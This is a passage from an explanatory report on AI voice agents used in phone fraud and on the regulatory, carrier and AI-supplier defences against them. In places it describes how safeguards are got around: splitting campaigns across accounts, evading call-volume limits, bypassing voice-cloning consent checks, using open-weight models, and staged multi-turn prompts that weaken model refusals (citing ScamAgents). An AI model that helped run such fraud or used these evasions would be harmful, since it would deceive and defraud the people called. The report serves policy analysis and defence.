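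The originating provider can still detect a campaign spread across many phone numbers, because it can add up all the calls on a customer's account. If one call in ten is answered, the account in the example shows 90,000 unanswered calls a day, and phone companies already treat a large number of unanswered calls as a warning sign. To hide that total, the fraudster has to split the campaign among many accounts and pass a customer check for each. Account-level monitoring and customer vetting therefore reinforce each other, provided the originating provider wants to catch the caller.

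Neither would easily catch a fraudster who calls only 200 carefully chosen people a day, because the account would look like a small business's. Traceback could, because it needs only one bad call. Bercu told the House committee that traceback had proved "uniquely effective and adaptable" as attacks became more targeted, though he was describing his own organisation's work.

Finding that one call is difficult. Suppose investigators' honeypots make up one in 10,000 of the numbers a caller might dial. A campaign of a million random calls would reach about 100 honeypots, but a campaign of 5,000 would have only a 39% chance of reaching any. A fraudster working from a list of real bank customers would probably reach none. Tracing targeted calls therefore depends on reports from victims, banks and people who hang up in time.

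Published results conflict. USTelecom's *Illegal Robocalls Issue Brief* (2025) says scam robocalls have fallen by more than 80% from their peak, and credits tracing and enforcement. Commsrisk, a website critical of American robocall policy, points out that robocall complaints to the FTC doubled between December 2024 and September 2025. Comparing two single months can exaggerate a trend, but the monthly average also rose. It was about 113,000 complaints in 2025, some 40,000 more than in 2024, according to The National Law Review's *Don't Leave Your Robocall Obligations Behind in 2026!* (2026).

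Both sources could be right if callers have replaced mass recordings with calls that annoy or frighten people more. Complaints might also have risen because more people chose to report. Neither source separates recordings from AI conversations, so the figures don't measure how well the tools work against AI agents. Blocking individual numbers will probably lose more of its usefulness than account-level monitoring and fast tracing will.

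### The register and the companies removed from it

The FCC opened the Robocall Mitigation Database in April 2021. It contained over 11,000 filings by July 2026, according to the FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026). In its filing, each phone company describes how it prevents illegal calls and states whether it signs its calls. Other companies may accept calls directly from that company only while it is listed, so removing it should cut it off from the American phone network.

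For years, the FCC rarely used this power on a large scale. In December 2024 it ordered 2,411 companies to correct their filings or explain why they should stay. In early August 2025 it removed 185 companies. Each had appeared in at least one traceback as the source of a call, the call's entry point from abroad, or a company that failed to respond. Later that month it removed over 1,200 more.

The 185 is the more informative number because those companies had a documented link to suspicious calls. The FCC's *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (2026) attributes the removals as a whole to deficient filings, and a company can file bad paperwork without carrying many bad calls. If 25 carriers account for 80% of illegal calls, as David Frankel's analysis suggests, which companies the FCC removes matters more than how many.

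YouMail's monthly robocall count reached a low in October 2025, two months after the removals, but then rose again. This fits the Congressional Research Service's observation that robocalls often fall after a crackdown and then recover as callers adapt. The count also includes legal calls, so we can't tell from it how much the removals reduced illegal ones.

State officials have put pressure on the companies that accept bad traffic. In August 2025 a group of 51 attorneys general warned 37 providers. The National Law Review reports that the campaign later warned 99 companies further along the route, and that 13 companies were off the register by January 2026. In December 2025 the group also wrote to four larger carriers, Lumen, Peerless, Bandwidth and Inteliquent, to ask how they would address its concerns.

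Since 5 February 2026, the standard fine for filing false information has been $10,000, up from $3,000, and companies have had to report changes within ten business days, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FCC strengthens Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026).

In July the FCC proposed stricter rules that would let it remove a company from the register for the worst conduct without first giving the company time to correct the problem. It asked about independent audits, financial guarantees and a way to ban people who return under a new company name. It also asked how quickly other companies must stop accepting calls from a company it has removed. The proposed definition of a phone company would sometimes include dialling platforms, cloud services and call centres, so some businesses that run AI agents could have to register.

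### What the 2026 vetting proposals would require

Originating providers already have to take "affirmative, effective measures" to keep illegal callers off their networks, but the rule doesn't specify those measures. In April 2026 the FCC (2026) argued that these providers are in the best position to stop illegal calls because they can check customers before their first call.

Under the FCC's proposal, a provider would collect and verify a customer's name, physical address and other details before switching on the service, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes to Clarify and Expand Know-Your-Customer Obligations for Voice Providers* (2026). The provider would check again when warning signs appeared and keep the records for four years after the customer left. DLA Piper's *FCC seeks more prescriptive KYC obligations for originating providers* (2026) puts the standard fine for a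 violation at $2,500 per call. At that rate, the 3,978 calls that Lingo wrongly signed could have cost it $9.9 million instead of $1 million.

The FCC also asked whether to protect companies from penalties if they use effective AI systems to vet customers and prevent illegal calls. Such software could look for applications that share an address, a payment card or a writing style. But fraudsters can also use AI to write convincing applications, so the protection would have to depend on how many bad customers a system catches.

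The May proposal on upstream providers is stricter. The FCC would require every company to collect the following about each company that sends it calls:

- a real business address, which could not be a post box or a virtual office
- everyone who owns 10% or more of the company
- any criminal or regulatory investigations of the company or its leaders in the past five years
- the kinds of customers it serves

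The company would have to verify the answers, monitor the traffic and refuse service to a likely source of illegal calls. The current rule covers only a "high volume" of illegal traffic, and the FCC would remove that limit. This matters particularly for AI calls because a fraud that relies on long conversations can do a lot of damage without many calls.

The FCC would check companies more closely than callers because there are far fewer companies. The United States had 471 million retail phone connections in June 2024 and about 11,000 registered providers, each of which deals directly with a small share of the others. A provider can vet a few dozen business partners in depth, but vetting millions of households the same way would be slow and intrusive.

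Comments on customer vetting were due by 25 June and replies by 27 July, according to Mondaq's *FCC Sets Comment Deadlines in the Expanded Know Your Customer Rulemaking Proceeding* (2026). Neither vetting proposal appears to have become a final rule by early December. Even if the FCC adopted the upstream rules that month, they would not take effect for at least a year, and companies would then have six months to review their existing partners.

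### The law on AI voices

The TCPA doesn't define an "artificial" voice. In February 2024, the FCC ruled that the term covers AI-generated voices "because a person is not speaking them" (*Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls*). It also rejected any exception for technology claimed to be equivalent to a live agent.

Consent under the TCPA must be in writing if the call contains advertising. Callers don't need consent in an emergency or under a specific exemption. The caller must say at the start which business or person is responsible for the call, and a sales call must include a way to opt out of further calls. The ruling does not require the agent to say that it is an AI.

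The U.S. Code's *Restrictions on use of telephone equipment* bars calls to mobile phones without consent "using any automatic telephone dialing system or an artificial or prerecorded voice", so either the dialling system or the voice is enough. The clause on home lines refers only to the voice. The statute therefore doesn't support the Congressional Research Service's statement, made about family-emergency scams, that a cloned-voice call would not legally be a robocall "unless an autodialer were also used".

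The TCPA's restrictions apply even if a fraudster dials a mobile phone by hand and plays a cloned voice. The FCC's ruling also counts any call with an artificial voice as a robocall. The Congressional Research Service may have been relying on its own definition of a robocall as an autodialled call with a recorded or artificial voice. A harder case would be a fraudster who speaks live through voice-changing software, because a person is speaking the words.

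Someone who receives an unlawful call can sue for $500 or their actual loss, whichever is greater, and a court can triple the award if the violation was deliberate. A company that made 10,000 AI sales calls without consent could owe $5 million. The threat of such lawsuits deters identifiable businesses with assets, but not fraudsters who can't be found.

### Consent, disclosure and the bills in Congress

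Legal telemarketers may find it harder to get people's consent than to get an AI agent. Many buy consent from websites that collect people's details and pass them to a long list of sellers. The FCC adopted a rule that would have required separate consent for each seller, but a federal appeals court struck it down on 24 January 2025, three days before it was due to take effect, because the FCC had exceeded its powers. The commission formally repealed the rule that July. A single form can therefore still lead to calls from many companies.

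Withdrawing consent has also become more complicated. Until recently, people could do so by any reasonable method. Under rules that took effect on 25 November 2026, a caller can choose one permitted method, such as a website, and ignore requests made any other way, according to Wiley's *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes* (2026). A company that uses an AI agent to remind people about bills could apparently ignore their requests to the agent to stop calling, though it would have to explain its chosen method clearly during the call.

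In September 2024 the FCC proposed making callers disclose that a call is AI-generated. The proposal, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), would also have required callers to explain their use of AI when asking for consent. According to Perkins Coie's *FCC Proposes New Rules AI-Generated Content Calls and Texts*, the definition of an AI-generated call covered only outgoing calls, so an AI customer-service agent that answers the phone would have been exempt. The commission does not appear to have adopted the proposal or formally withdrawn it.

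Several bills would fill some of these gaps, though none had received a hearing specifically about robocalls by May 2026:

- The QUIET Act would require robocalls to disclose the use of AI that imitates a human. It would also double the maximum penalties for using AI to impersonate someone in order to defraud or harm people.
- H.R. 334 would require AI-generated messages to identify the caller, and the caller's system to release the line within five seconds of learning that the person has hung up.
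- The Foreign Robocall Elimination Act would create a task force on calls from abroad and introduce a bond of up to $100,000 for phone companies. The Senate version makes the bond compulsory, while the House version lets the FCC decide whether it is needed.

Any of them that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to start again.

If the 2019 sales trial is any guide, a disclosure rule would hurt honest companies far more than criminals, who would ignore it. It could help people decide whether to continue a legal call, but it might also lead them to assume that a caller who doesn't mention AI is human.

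### Fines that go unpaid

Kramer's unpaid FCC fine is not unusual. The Justice Department actively pursued two of nine cases the FCC referred to it between January 2018 and November 2023. Neither agency collected any of the robocall penalties imposed in 2023.

In 2024, a court ordered an Idaho resident to pay $9.9 million for thousands of spoofed calls. The same year, a company accused of helping to deliver billions of illegal calls agreed to a $10 million penalty, but the government suspended payment because the company couldn't afford it.

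The FTC has done better. The National Law Review reports 151 enforcement actions over Do Not Call and other robocall violations, 147 of which had ended by January 2026. They had brought in over $178 million in penalties and $112 million in refunds and surrendered profits. Together, these sums equal about a twelfth of what Americans reported losing in 2025 alone to impostors who reached them by phone or any other means.

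An earlier Senate bill would have let the FCC go to court itself if the Justice Department didn't act in time. The commission would have needed more lawyers, and winning in court would not help when the caller is abroad or has spent the money. Removing a phone company from the register is faster and doesn't require finding the company's assets, which may be why the FCC has relied on it more.

### What Britain, Australia and Singapore chose

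In February 2024, Britain's regulator, Ofcom, announced that the country would not adopt STIR/SHAKEN for the time being, and focused on a simpler check instead. When a call from abroad displays a British landline number, the number is usually false, so phone companies can block the call without a signature. TalkTalk, an early adopter, reported a 65% fall in complaints about scam calls. That is a large fall for a cheap measure, but the figure comes from one company and has no comparison group.

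Mobile numbers are harder to screen, because a British traveller's call home also arrives from abroad. The phone company has to check whether the phone is roaming before it blocks the call. The method also doesn't stop a fraudster who rents a British number and calls from within the British network.

Since December 2020, an industry code has required Australian phone companies to detect, trace and block scam calls. They had reported blocking more than two billion by the end of 2024. That count is hard to interpret because it rises both when blocking improves and when criminals call more often. Reported losses to scams of all kinds fell by about 26% in 2024, to A$2.03 billion. Australia had also opened a national anti-scam centre in 2023, and its banks had tightened their checks, so call blocking can account for only part of the fall.

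Singapore has focused on who pays for scam losses. Since December 2024, a bank that neglects certain duties has had to reimburse victims of some phishing scams. If the bank fulfilled its duties but the phone company did not, the phone company pays. However, the phone companies' duties concern text messages, so someone deceived by an AI voice call would have no claim against them under this scheme.

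### Making phone companies pay

Supporters of the American bond proposal think that changing phone companies' incentives would work better than keeping up with criminals' technology. If a company could lose its bond for carrying scam traffic, the insurer behind the bond would have a reason to examine the company closely, and might refuse to cover the worst ones. This would work however the caller produced the voice, and it would put pressure on companies inside the United States even when the caller is out of reach.

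At the proposed $2,500 per call, however, a $100,000 bond would pay the fines for only 40 calls. A dishonest company that expected to earn more than $100,000 before being caught could treat the bond as a business expense, so the insurer's refusal to cover a company probably matters more than the size of the bond.

Small honest companies could struggle to afford even that sum. The Congressional Research Service warns that a bond might take money from the network upgrades they need to sign their calls. Phone companies also urged caution over stricter customer vetting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Weighs Efforts to Address Robocalls as Industry Pushes Back* (2026). A bond that rose with call traffic would be fairer to a rural carrier and a stronger deterrent to a company that carries millions of calls a day.

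Liability can also cause too much blocking. Suppose a phone company earns one cent on a typical call and has to pay $2,500 for every illegal call it carries, however careful it was. It would lose money on any customer whose calls led to more than one penalty per 250,000. The safest policy would be to turn away anyone who makes a lot of automated calls, including clinics, schools and pharmacies.

The FCC's proposed fine is less severe because a company would owe it only if it had failed to do the required checks on a customer. That gives companies a reason to check customers rather than refuse them, but it also makes the choice of required checks very important. A fraudster's front company will pass if the checks are too easy, and nobody will be liable, while small businesses may struggle to get phone service if the checks are too demanding.

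Under existing rules, a phone company may not block a call to 911 unless it has no doubt that the call is unlawful, and it must make all reasonable efforts not to block calls from emergency services. These protections don't cover a call such as a clinic's reminder. To balance the incentives, regulators could also penalise companies that keep blocking a legitimate caller after receiving proof of the caller's identity.

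## What AI and calling-software companies can refuse

Phone companies judge callers mostly by numbers, call lengths and complaints. The companies that supply the AI also process the words used in the call, so they could recognise a fraudulent script before anyone's phone rings. But one call usually involves several suppliers, and some handle only a small part of it.

Figueiredo and colleagues built ViKing, the agent in the role-played fraud, from ordinary commercial services. OpenAI supplied the language model, Google the speech recognition, ElevenLabs the voice, and Twilio the phone number and connection. The researchers wrote the software that joined these parts. Companies such as Retell AI and Vapi now sell this kind of software as a service, called an agent platform.

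### What each supplier can see and stop

| Supplier | What it handles | What it can check beforehand | What it can stop afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model developer | The operator's instructions and the text of both sides of the conversation | Who holds the account, and whether the model refuses a fraudulent instruction | The account's access to the model |
| Voice company | The words the agent is about to speak, and any recording a customer uploads for cloning | Whether the speaker consented, and whether the voice belongs to a public figure | A cloned voice or the whole account |
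| Agent platform | The instructions, the conversation, the numbers dialled and the call lengths | The customer's identity, the purpose of the calls and proof of consent | One agent, one phone number or the whole account |
| Telephony service | The calling and called numbers, the call lengths and the stream of sound | The customer's identity and right to use the number | The number or the account |

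A developer that uses a speech-to-speech model such as GPT-Live-1 gets the language model and the voice from one company.

The company running the agent platform can usually see more of a calling campaign than the other companies involved. One set of instructions can govern thousands of calls, so a reviewer who reads those instructions learns what the whole campaign is for. An investigator would have to listen to many different workers to learn as much about a human call centre.

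### What the suppliers' rules forbid

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) prohibit "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation", as well as political campaigning. According to OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, a campaign may use the company's models to draft a script for a person to read out, but not for robocalls or for an agent that talks to voters. The ban covers all users, including those who don't work for a campaign. OpenAI says it is meant to give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI.

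Those rules prohibit running an agent like Ashley on an OpenAI model. They also forbid automated campaign texts, so the companies that sold AI texting to campaigns in 2026 presumably used other developers' models, unless they broke the rules. If only one developer bans a use, campaigns may keep doing the same thing with another developer's model.

ElevenLabs, which began as a voice company, also runs an agent platform. Its *ElevenAgents Terms* (2026) require customers to tell people they are talking to an AI before the conversation starts. An agent that makes outgoing calls must begin with the name of the business and the purpose of the call, and must recognise and record any request to stop calling. The sample wording in the company's *Disclosure requirements* begins "Hi, I'm an AI assistant."

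ElevenLabs's terms are stricter than American law on disclosure and requests to stop calling. Customers must also keep evidence of any legally required consent for at least five years and show it to the company on request if someone complains.

Twilio's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) forbids customers from creating a false identity or misleading people about a call's origin. Its *Voice Services Policy* also prohibits a high monthly volume of unanswered calls from a single number and a low average call length. A fraudster's AI agent could stay within both limits by holding long conversations from many numbers, while a lawful debt collector that calls as often as Nutun's Zoey might not.

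Most of these contracts leave the customer responsible for obeying the law. Vapi's *Terms of Service* (2026), for example, require customers who break the TCPA to cover the company's resulting losses. A supplier can enforce that promise against a business with assets but not against a fraudster who signed up under a false name, so its own checks matter more than its contract.

### How suppliers check their customers

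ElevenLabs may ask for proof of a customer's identity, business and intended use before it assigns a phone number, and it can refuse to assign one. HighLevel's *Voice AI Outbound Calling Compliance Checks* (2026) describes software that confirms, before every outgoing AI call, that the customer has passed an identity check, that the person agreed to be called, and that the call falls within daily limits and permitted hours.

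Voice companies can also restrict cloning. ElevenLabs blocks the cloning of hundreds of public figures, according to Biometric Update's *Hi mom, it's me*. The block could stop another fake Biden call, but it can't protect private individuals whose voices fraudsters copy to deceive their relatives. ElevenLabs' *Safety* also lists a technical verification step for the company's Professional Voice Cloning tool.

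AI Front Desk, another agent supplier, limits outgoing calls to voices in its library that it has approved as licensed or synthetic. This rule is simpler because the company can check each voice against a list instead of judging whether a customer's recording is genuine.

Suppliers differ most in how closely they watch customers after sign-up. ElevenLabs uses AI classifiers, human reviewers and internal investigations to find misuse, and Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes a similar mix of automated systems and human review. By contrast, Phonely's *Acceptable Use Policy* states that the company "does not monitor or vet the content of calls". LiveKit, which supplies software for carrying live audio, does not actively monitor its services either, although its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) forbids customers to deceive people about whether a cloned voice is artificial. Companies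 that don't monitor calls depend on others to report fraud.

Suppliers also differ in how quickly they can act. ElevenLabs can cut off a single agent or phone number without the notice its contracts normally require. Vapi can suspend a customer immediately over a security risk or a serious legal risk to itself. For most other breaches, it must give the customer at least ten days to fix the problem before closing the account. Clear fraud should justify immediate suspension, but a dispute about consent for sales calls might not.

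Even a quick ban can come too late to stop recorded calls. ElevenLabs banned the account behind the fake Biden call and then tightened its rules on imitating public figures, according to GZERO Media's *Hello, yes, this is Scott's AI voice speaking*. But the calls had already gone out, and the company's software was needed only once, to make the recording. A live agent uses its suppliers' services throughout every call, so closing its account stops it at once.

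### Tests of voice-cloning safeguards

The best-known outside test is Consumer Reports' March 2025 study of six voice-cloning companies. Brookman (2025), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, told a Senate subcommittee that researchers took publicly available audio of a colleague and tried to clone the voice with each product.

ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo let users clone a voice after ticking a box, or making a similar declaration, to confirm that they had the right to do so. Descript and Resemble AI first required a specific spoken phrase. Descript, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo asked only for a name and an e-mail address to open an account. Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo therefore had neither a technical consent check nor a meaningful identity check, and only Resemble AI did better on both.

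A spoken phrase is not a secure check either. Consumer Reports noted that users could easily get around Descript's spoken-phrase check, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* points out that the Consumer Reports study was small, relied partly on companies' own accounts and did not get replies from all of them. The study showed that some products had no technical consent check, but it could not measure how often existing checks fail.

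Some of these products may have changed since they were tested. ElevenLabs now describes verification for its professional cloning tool, but that doesn't show whether its other cloning tools have a similar check. The Consumer Federation of America's complaint suggests that Speechify's consent check was still weak 16 months after the test, but an accusation is weaker evidence than a repeat test.

Stricter consent checks would not have affected ViKing, because Figueiredo and colleagues used ElevenLabs' ready-made voices. In Consumer Reports' recommendations, Brookman also says voice companies should automatically block audio that contains phrases common in scams. That might have affected ViKing, because it would cover ready-made voices as well as clones. But it could also block calls from real bank fraud departments, which contact people about suspicious payments and ask them to act quickly.

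Language models can refuse to take part in fraud, but *ScamAgents* (Badhe, 2025) found that this safeguard was weaker in long, staged conversations than against a single open request.

### Why a phone call is hard on watermarks

Suppliers can label synthetic speech in two main ways. They can attach signed information to an audio file, as ElevenLabs' *An update on our preparation for elections* describes, or they can add a watermark, which is a hidden pattern in the sound that software can detect.

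Information attached to an audio file does not reach the person who answers the phone, because a call transmits only the sound. A watermark in the sound could survive, but the call may damage it. A traditional phone line carries frequencies only up to about 3,400 hertz, well below the upper limit of human hearing, and mobile networks compress speech by discarding detail that listeners are unlikely to miss. A watermark that relies on high frequencies or fine detail would be damaged most. Companies would have to test a watermark on real calls to learn how well it survives. Consumer Reports recommended watermarks but did not test them.

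A watermark also helps only if someone checks for it. ElevenLabs has a public tool that checks whether an uploaded clip came from its software, but someone in the middle of a call can't easily use it. Brookman notes that California passed a law in 2024 requiring generative AI products to offer detection tools and embed hidden identifiers in what they produce. Even a perfect detector would flag a clinic's reminder call as well as a fraudster's call, because both use synthetic speech.

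Identifying the software may be more useful to investigators than to the person on the phone. Brookman cites a post in which the security company Pindrop named the speech software behind the fake Biden calls four days after they went out. A voice company that learns its software was involved can look for the account that produced the audio. ElevenLabs said on an older version of its safety page that it could trace audio back to an account.

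### The case for supplier control

In most of the AI frauds Brookman describes, fraudsters used commercial tools instead of building their own. Suppliers therefore have account and payment records that could help identify the fraudsters. A supplier can also stop every copy of an agent at once by closing one account, whereas a traceback can take days.

Closing accounts can make fraud unprofitable even if the fraudster can always open another. An answered call with Retell's default agent costs about 45 cents. Suppose each new account costs another $200 in false documents and set-up work. That adds 20 cents per answered call if the supplier closes the account after 1,000 of them, and $2 if it does so after 100. In the second case, the agent costs about $2.45 per answered call, more than the $1.82 for an American telemarketer who talks for half of each paid hour.

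American law may already require suppliers to take some precautions. Brookman cites the FTC's successful case against QChex, a company that let customers create cheques for any bank account without reasonable safeguards to ensure they controlled it. He argues that AI suppliers that ignore foreseeable misuse could be breaking the same law against unfair business practices.

Under that law, a supplier would have to take precautions that are worth their cost, but would not be liable for every crime a customer commits. It would therefore have less reason to turn away honest callers than a phone company automatically liable for every illegal call. Enforcement is the weak point, since the FTC had only 1,221 staff for all its consumer-protection and competition work in May 2025.

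### Models that nobody can switch off

The most serious objection is that anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, where the supplier has no account to close and cannot see what the model is doing. Figueiredo and colleagues considered several such models for ViKing, as well as speech recognition and synthesis software that runs locally. They chose OpenAI's model in 2024 because it was quicker and more fluent, but open-weight models have since overtaken the version they used, so quality is no longer much of an obstacle.

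The same problem affects calling software. LiveKit's policy covers its cloud service, but its platform is open source. A fraudster who runs a copy on a private server has no account for the company to suspend.

A fraudster who runs the AI and calling software privately still needs a phone number and a connection to the phone network, so phone companies can stop the calls. Running hundreds of conversations at once also takes skill and computing power. Refusals by suppliers should therefore deter amateurs more than organised gangs, though this difference could shrink if skilled groups rent ready-made systems to everyone else.

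### When no supplier sees the whole call

Vapi connects models and voices from many companies, and its customers can use their own accounts with those companies. ElevenLabs also lets customers bring their own language model and phone service. The model developer may then see a conversation without knowing it is a phone call. The phone provider sees thousands of calls but does not examine what is said in them.

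Privacy settings that hospitals have good reason to want can also remove evidence of fraud. If a customer turns on Vapi's "zero data retention" option, the platform keeps no audio, transcript or log after a call ends.

Suppliers could reduce both problems by giving each call a shared reference number and keeping a short record of the accounts, phone numbers and time, but not the conversation. A company that closed an account for fraud could then warn the other suppliers behind the same calls. The suppliers would need a way to correct mistakes, or one false accusation could shut an honest business out of every service.

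### Lawful calls that look like abuse

In *Urgent* (2026), a thread on Retell AI's customer forum, a company that makes AI calls for estate agents complained that Retell had been blocking its calls since 19 February. The company said it phoned only people who had filled in a web form and agreed to be contacted, and that it had received no explanation. It listed seven blocked attempts over five days and later confirmed that the problem was solved.

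Nobody in the thread gave the reason for the block. One attempt was at 10:47 p.m. Eastern time, when even a lawful sales call can look suspicious. The block may have been a false alarm, or the software may have detected something the customer had overlooked.

False alarms can outnumber real frauds because most customers are honest. Suppose a platform has 10,000 customers, of whom 50 are fraudsters. If its software flags 90% of the fraudsters and 2% of the honest customers, it will flag 45 fraudsters and 199 honest customers. The platform could limit the harm to honest customers by pausing only the suspicious agent and having a person review the case within hours. ElevenLabs' *Prohibited Use Policy* (2026) promises customers a way to appeal but sets no deadline for a decision.

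Suppliers can also refuse calls that the law allows. Even if the FCC granted Club for Growth's petition, OpenAI's rules would bar campaigns from using its models for the calls. People who dislike political robocalls may welcome that, while others may object to private companies deciding which campaign methods are acceptable. A campaign can, however, switch to a supplier with different rules.

### What an audit would have to measure

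An auditor could open accounts with each supplier and run imitation frauds on volunteers who had agreed to take part, using invented names and bank details. The audit should include lawful campaigns too, because a supplier that refused everyone would otherwise get a perfect score. It would need to measure:

- the share of fraudulent campaigns that the supplier refuses at sign-up, with separate results for cloned and stock voices
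- the number of answered calls each remaining fraud completes before the supplier stops it
- how easily a banned customer can return under another name
- the share of lawful campaigns that the supplier blocks, and how long it takes to restore them
- how often a detector recognises the supplier's voices after a real landline or mobile call, and how often it mistakes a human voice for one of them

An auditor would need to test each supplier many times. If a supplier stopped all of 30 imitation frauds, its true failure rate could still be nearly 10%. Stopping all of 300 would lower that upper limit to about 1%. The tests should also be unannounced, so that suppliers could not give the auditor's accounts special attention.

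The auditor could measure how easily fraudsters could avoid these suppliers by asking a competent developer to rebuild the same agent with open-weight models and recording the time, the cost and any loss of quality. If the work took a weekend and the agent performed just as well, stricter commercial suppliers would do little to stop a determined fraudster. If it took months, their refusals would protect people from fraudsters who lacked the skill or money to build their own agent.

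## Screening calls and deciding whether to answer

Calls that get past the phone companies and AI suppliers reach a person, who has to decide whether to pick up and then whether to believe the caller. Trust in the phone therefore has two measurable parts: how often people answer and how often they act on what they hear. The two can move in opposite directions. Someone who answers one unknown call in twenty but obeys that caller is easier to defraud than someone who answers every call but hangs up at any request for money.

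### How often people answer

Americans seem especially reluctant to answer unknown numbers. *42% of People Never Answer Calls from Numbers They Don't Recognize* (Collins, 2026) describes a poll in which older people were the least likely to pick up. The poll is probably YouGov's February survey of 26,684 American adults (YouGov, 2026), in which 53% said they were getting more calls from unknown numbers than five years earlier.

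For Britain, the most detailed source is *Experiences of suspicious calls, texts and app messages* (2024), a survey for the telecoms regulator Ofcom, and YouGov (2025) asked a simpler question. Zhou (2026), on the Chinese news site Huxiu, quotes figures from Shanghai's consumer council. Hiya's *Eroding trust is crippling the voice channel* covers more than 12,000 people in six countries.

| Place and date | Source | Response to unknown numbers |
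|---|---|---|
| United States, February 2026 | Collins | 42% never answer, 34% rarely, 17% sometimes, 5% always |
| Six countries, 2026 | Hiya | 14% answer at once, 28% reject the call, 41% wait to see if the caller leaves a voicemail |
| Great Britain, May 2025 | YouGov | 28% would typically answer, 69% would not |
| United Kingdom, early 2024 | Ofcom | 12% never answer, 30% rarely, 29% sometimes, 20% usually, 8% always |
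| China, 2025 | Zhou | People missed 68% of such calls, and those aged 25 to 40 missed 76% |

Only the Chinese figures measure a share of calls. The others are based on people's own accounts of their habits, including Hiya's claim, quoted earlier, that 86% of unidentified calls go unanswered. That figure is the share of people who did not say they answer at once, so it can't be used as an answer rate.

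Answer rates can be lower than the surveys suggest. Nicole Schlinger, whose company CampaignHQ phones voters for Republican campaigns, reports in Campaigns & Elections' *What iOS 26 Actually Means for Campaign Calls and Texts* that people answered 6.5% of dials in one type of advocacy campaign.

### A decline that began before AI

Telephone polls provide the longest record. Pew Research Center reached an adult in 90% of the households it tried in 1997 but 62% in 2012, according to MarketingCharts (2012). The share of households that gave an interview fell from 36% to 9% over the same period.

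People who answered also became less willing to talk. Gallup found that half of those who answered in 1997 agreed to an interview, compared with a quarter in 2017. Of those who started, 92% finished in 1997 and 84% in 2017, so an answered call led to a finished interview 46% of the time in 1997 and 21% of the time in 2017. No AI agent could hold a phone conversation in those years, so AI cannot have caused the decline.

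There is much less evidence of a decline since then. Ofcom asked the same question in August 2022, before ChatGPT, and in early 2024. In both years, 57% of mobile users who check the number said they answered unknown callers at least sometimes. The share who usually or always answered rose from 25% to 28%. YouGov also found 28% in May 2025, though it asked a different question. Ofcom's surveys do contain slight evidence of a decline, since the share of people "very unlikely" to answer an unfamiliar British mobile number rose from 25% to 28%.

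All these British surveys predate the full-duplex voice models of 2026, so they can't show how people respond to the newest agents. The large telephone health survey run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may be a better test, because later rounds could reveal a new decline if their rates are calculated in the same way. CDC's *BRFSS Combined Landline and Cell Phone Weighted Response Rates by State, 2023* gives a median response rate of 44.6% and a median cooperation rate of 76.5%. These are far above Pew's and Gallup's, but the surveys differ, and CDC's *BRFSS 2024 Summary Data Quality Report* explains that the response rate depends on assumptions about how many of the people not interviewed were eligible.

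### How often people act on a call

Surveys measure this part of trust mainly by asking people whether they have been tricked. AP-NORC's *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily* (2026) found that 24% of American adults had at some point been tricked into giving personal information and 17% into giving money. Those figures cover texts, e-mails and online messages as well as calls, and a single poll can't show a trend.

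British payment data come closer to isolating the phone's role in fraud. Ofcom (2025), citing the banking association UK Finance, reports that telecoms services played a part in 16% of the 2024 cases in which fraudsters persuaded someone to make a payment, though that figure may include text messages.

None of these figures measure whether people still act on legitimate calls. A customer who hangs up when their bank's fraud team rings about a suspicious payment is being careful, but the bank can't then use that call to check the payment with them.

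### When answering pays

A simple model shows why people might ignore all unknown calls even when most of them are honest. Suppose a wanted call is worth G to the person who answers, an unwanted call costs L, and a share b of the calls is unwanted. The average call brings a gain of (1 − b) × G and a loss of b × L, so answering pays only if:

**b < G / (G + L)**

If G is 2 and L is 8, the limit is 20%. Suppose 300 of 1,000 calls are unwanted, and the phone labels 60% of the wanted calls "verified". The table shows what happens if the phone also puts that label on 10% or 50% of the unwanted calls.

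| Calls the person answers | Wanted | Unwanted | Share unwanted | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 700 | 300 | 30% | −1,000 |
| Labelled calls, if 10% of unwanted calls have the label | 420 | 30 | 6.7% | +600 |
| Unlabelled calls, in the same case | 280 | 270 | 49% | −1,600 |
| Labelled calls, if 50% of unwanted calls have the label | 420 | 150 | 26% | −360 |

Without a label, nobody should answer, even though 700 callers have a good reason to ring. With a fairly reliable label, 420 of those calls get answered and the other 280 do not. The label becomes worthless if half of the unwanted calls also carry it.

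In this example, the label stops being useful once it appears on 35% of unwanted calls. Numeracle estimates that 48% of illegal calls have an A attestation, which would be well above that threshold. A reliable tick therefore needs stricter checks than the A rating seems to have had.

The actual share of unwanted calls can be far higher than 30%. Telemarketing and scams made up 58% of American robocalls in February, according to YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 3.8 Billion Robocalls in February* (2026). At that share, answering is worthwhile only if the benefit of a wanted call is at least 1.4 times the harm of an unwanted one. Zhou counted 76 calls in a month, of which 13 came from couriers or food-delivery riders and the rest from sellers and fraudsters. For Zhou, the benefit would have to be almost five times the harm.

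AI can make answering less worthwhile without adding calls. If more persuasive callers raised L from 8 to 18, the share of unwanted calls at which answering stops being worthwhile would fall from 20% to 10%. But L also depends on what people do after they pick up. Someone who hangs up on every stranger who asks for money might lose only a few seconds of attention. If that loss is 0.5, answering is worthwhile until 80% of calls are unwanted.

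The value of a wanted call also varies from person to person. Patients waiting for test results and people looking for work may have good reason to answer everything. A fraudster with a list of such people would get a much better answer rate than one who dialled at random.

### What happens when honest callers leave

Honest callers who can't get through have a reason to switch to another channel, which leaves a higher share of unwanted calls for people who still answer. If half of the 700 wanted callers in the example switched to text, the unwanted share would rise from 30% to 46% with no increase in scams. More people would then stop answering, which would lead more honest callers to leave.

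A company that makes one in every million calls keeps all the extra sales it gets from pestering people, but suffers only about a millionth of the harm when people stop answering their phones. Honest companies can therefore contribute to the problem too, like the debt collector whose AI agent averages 22 call attempts per account each month.

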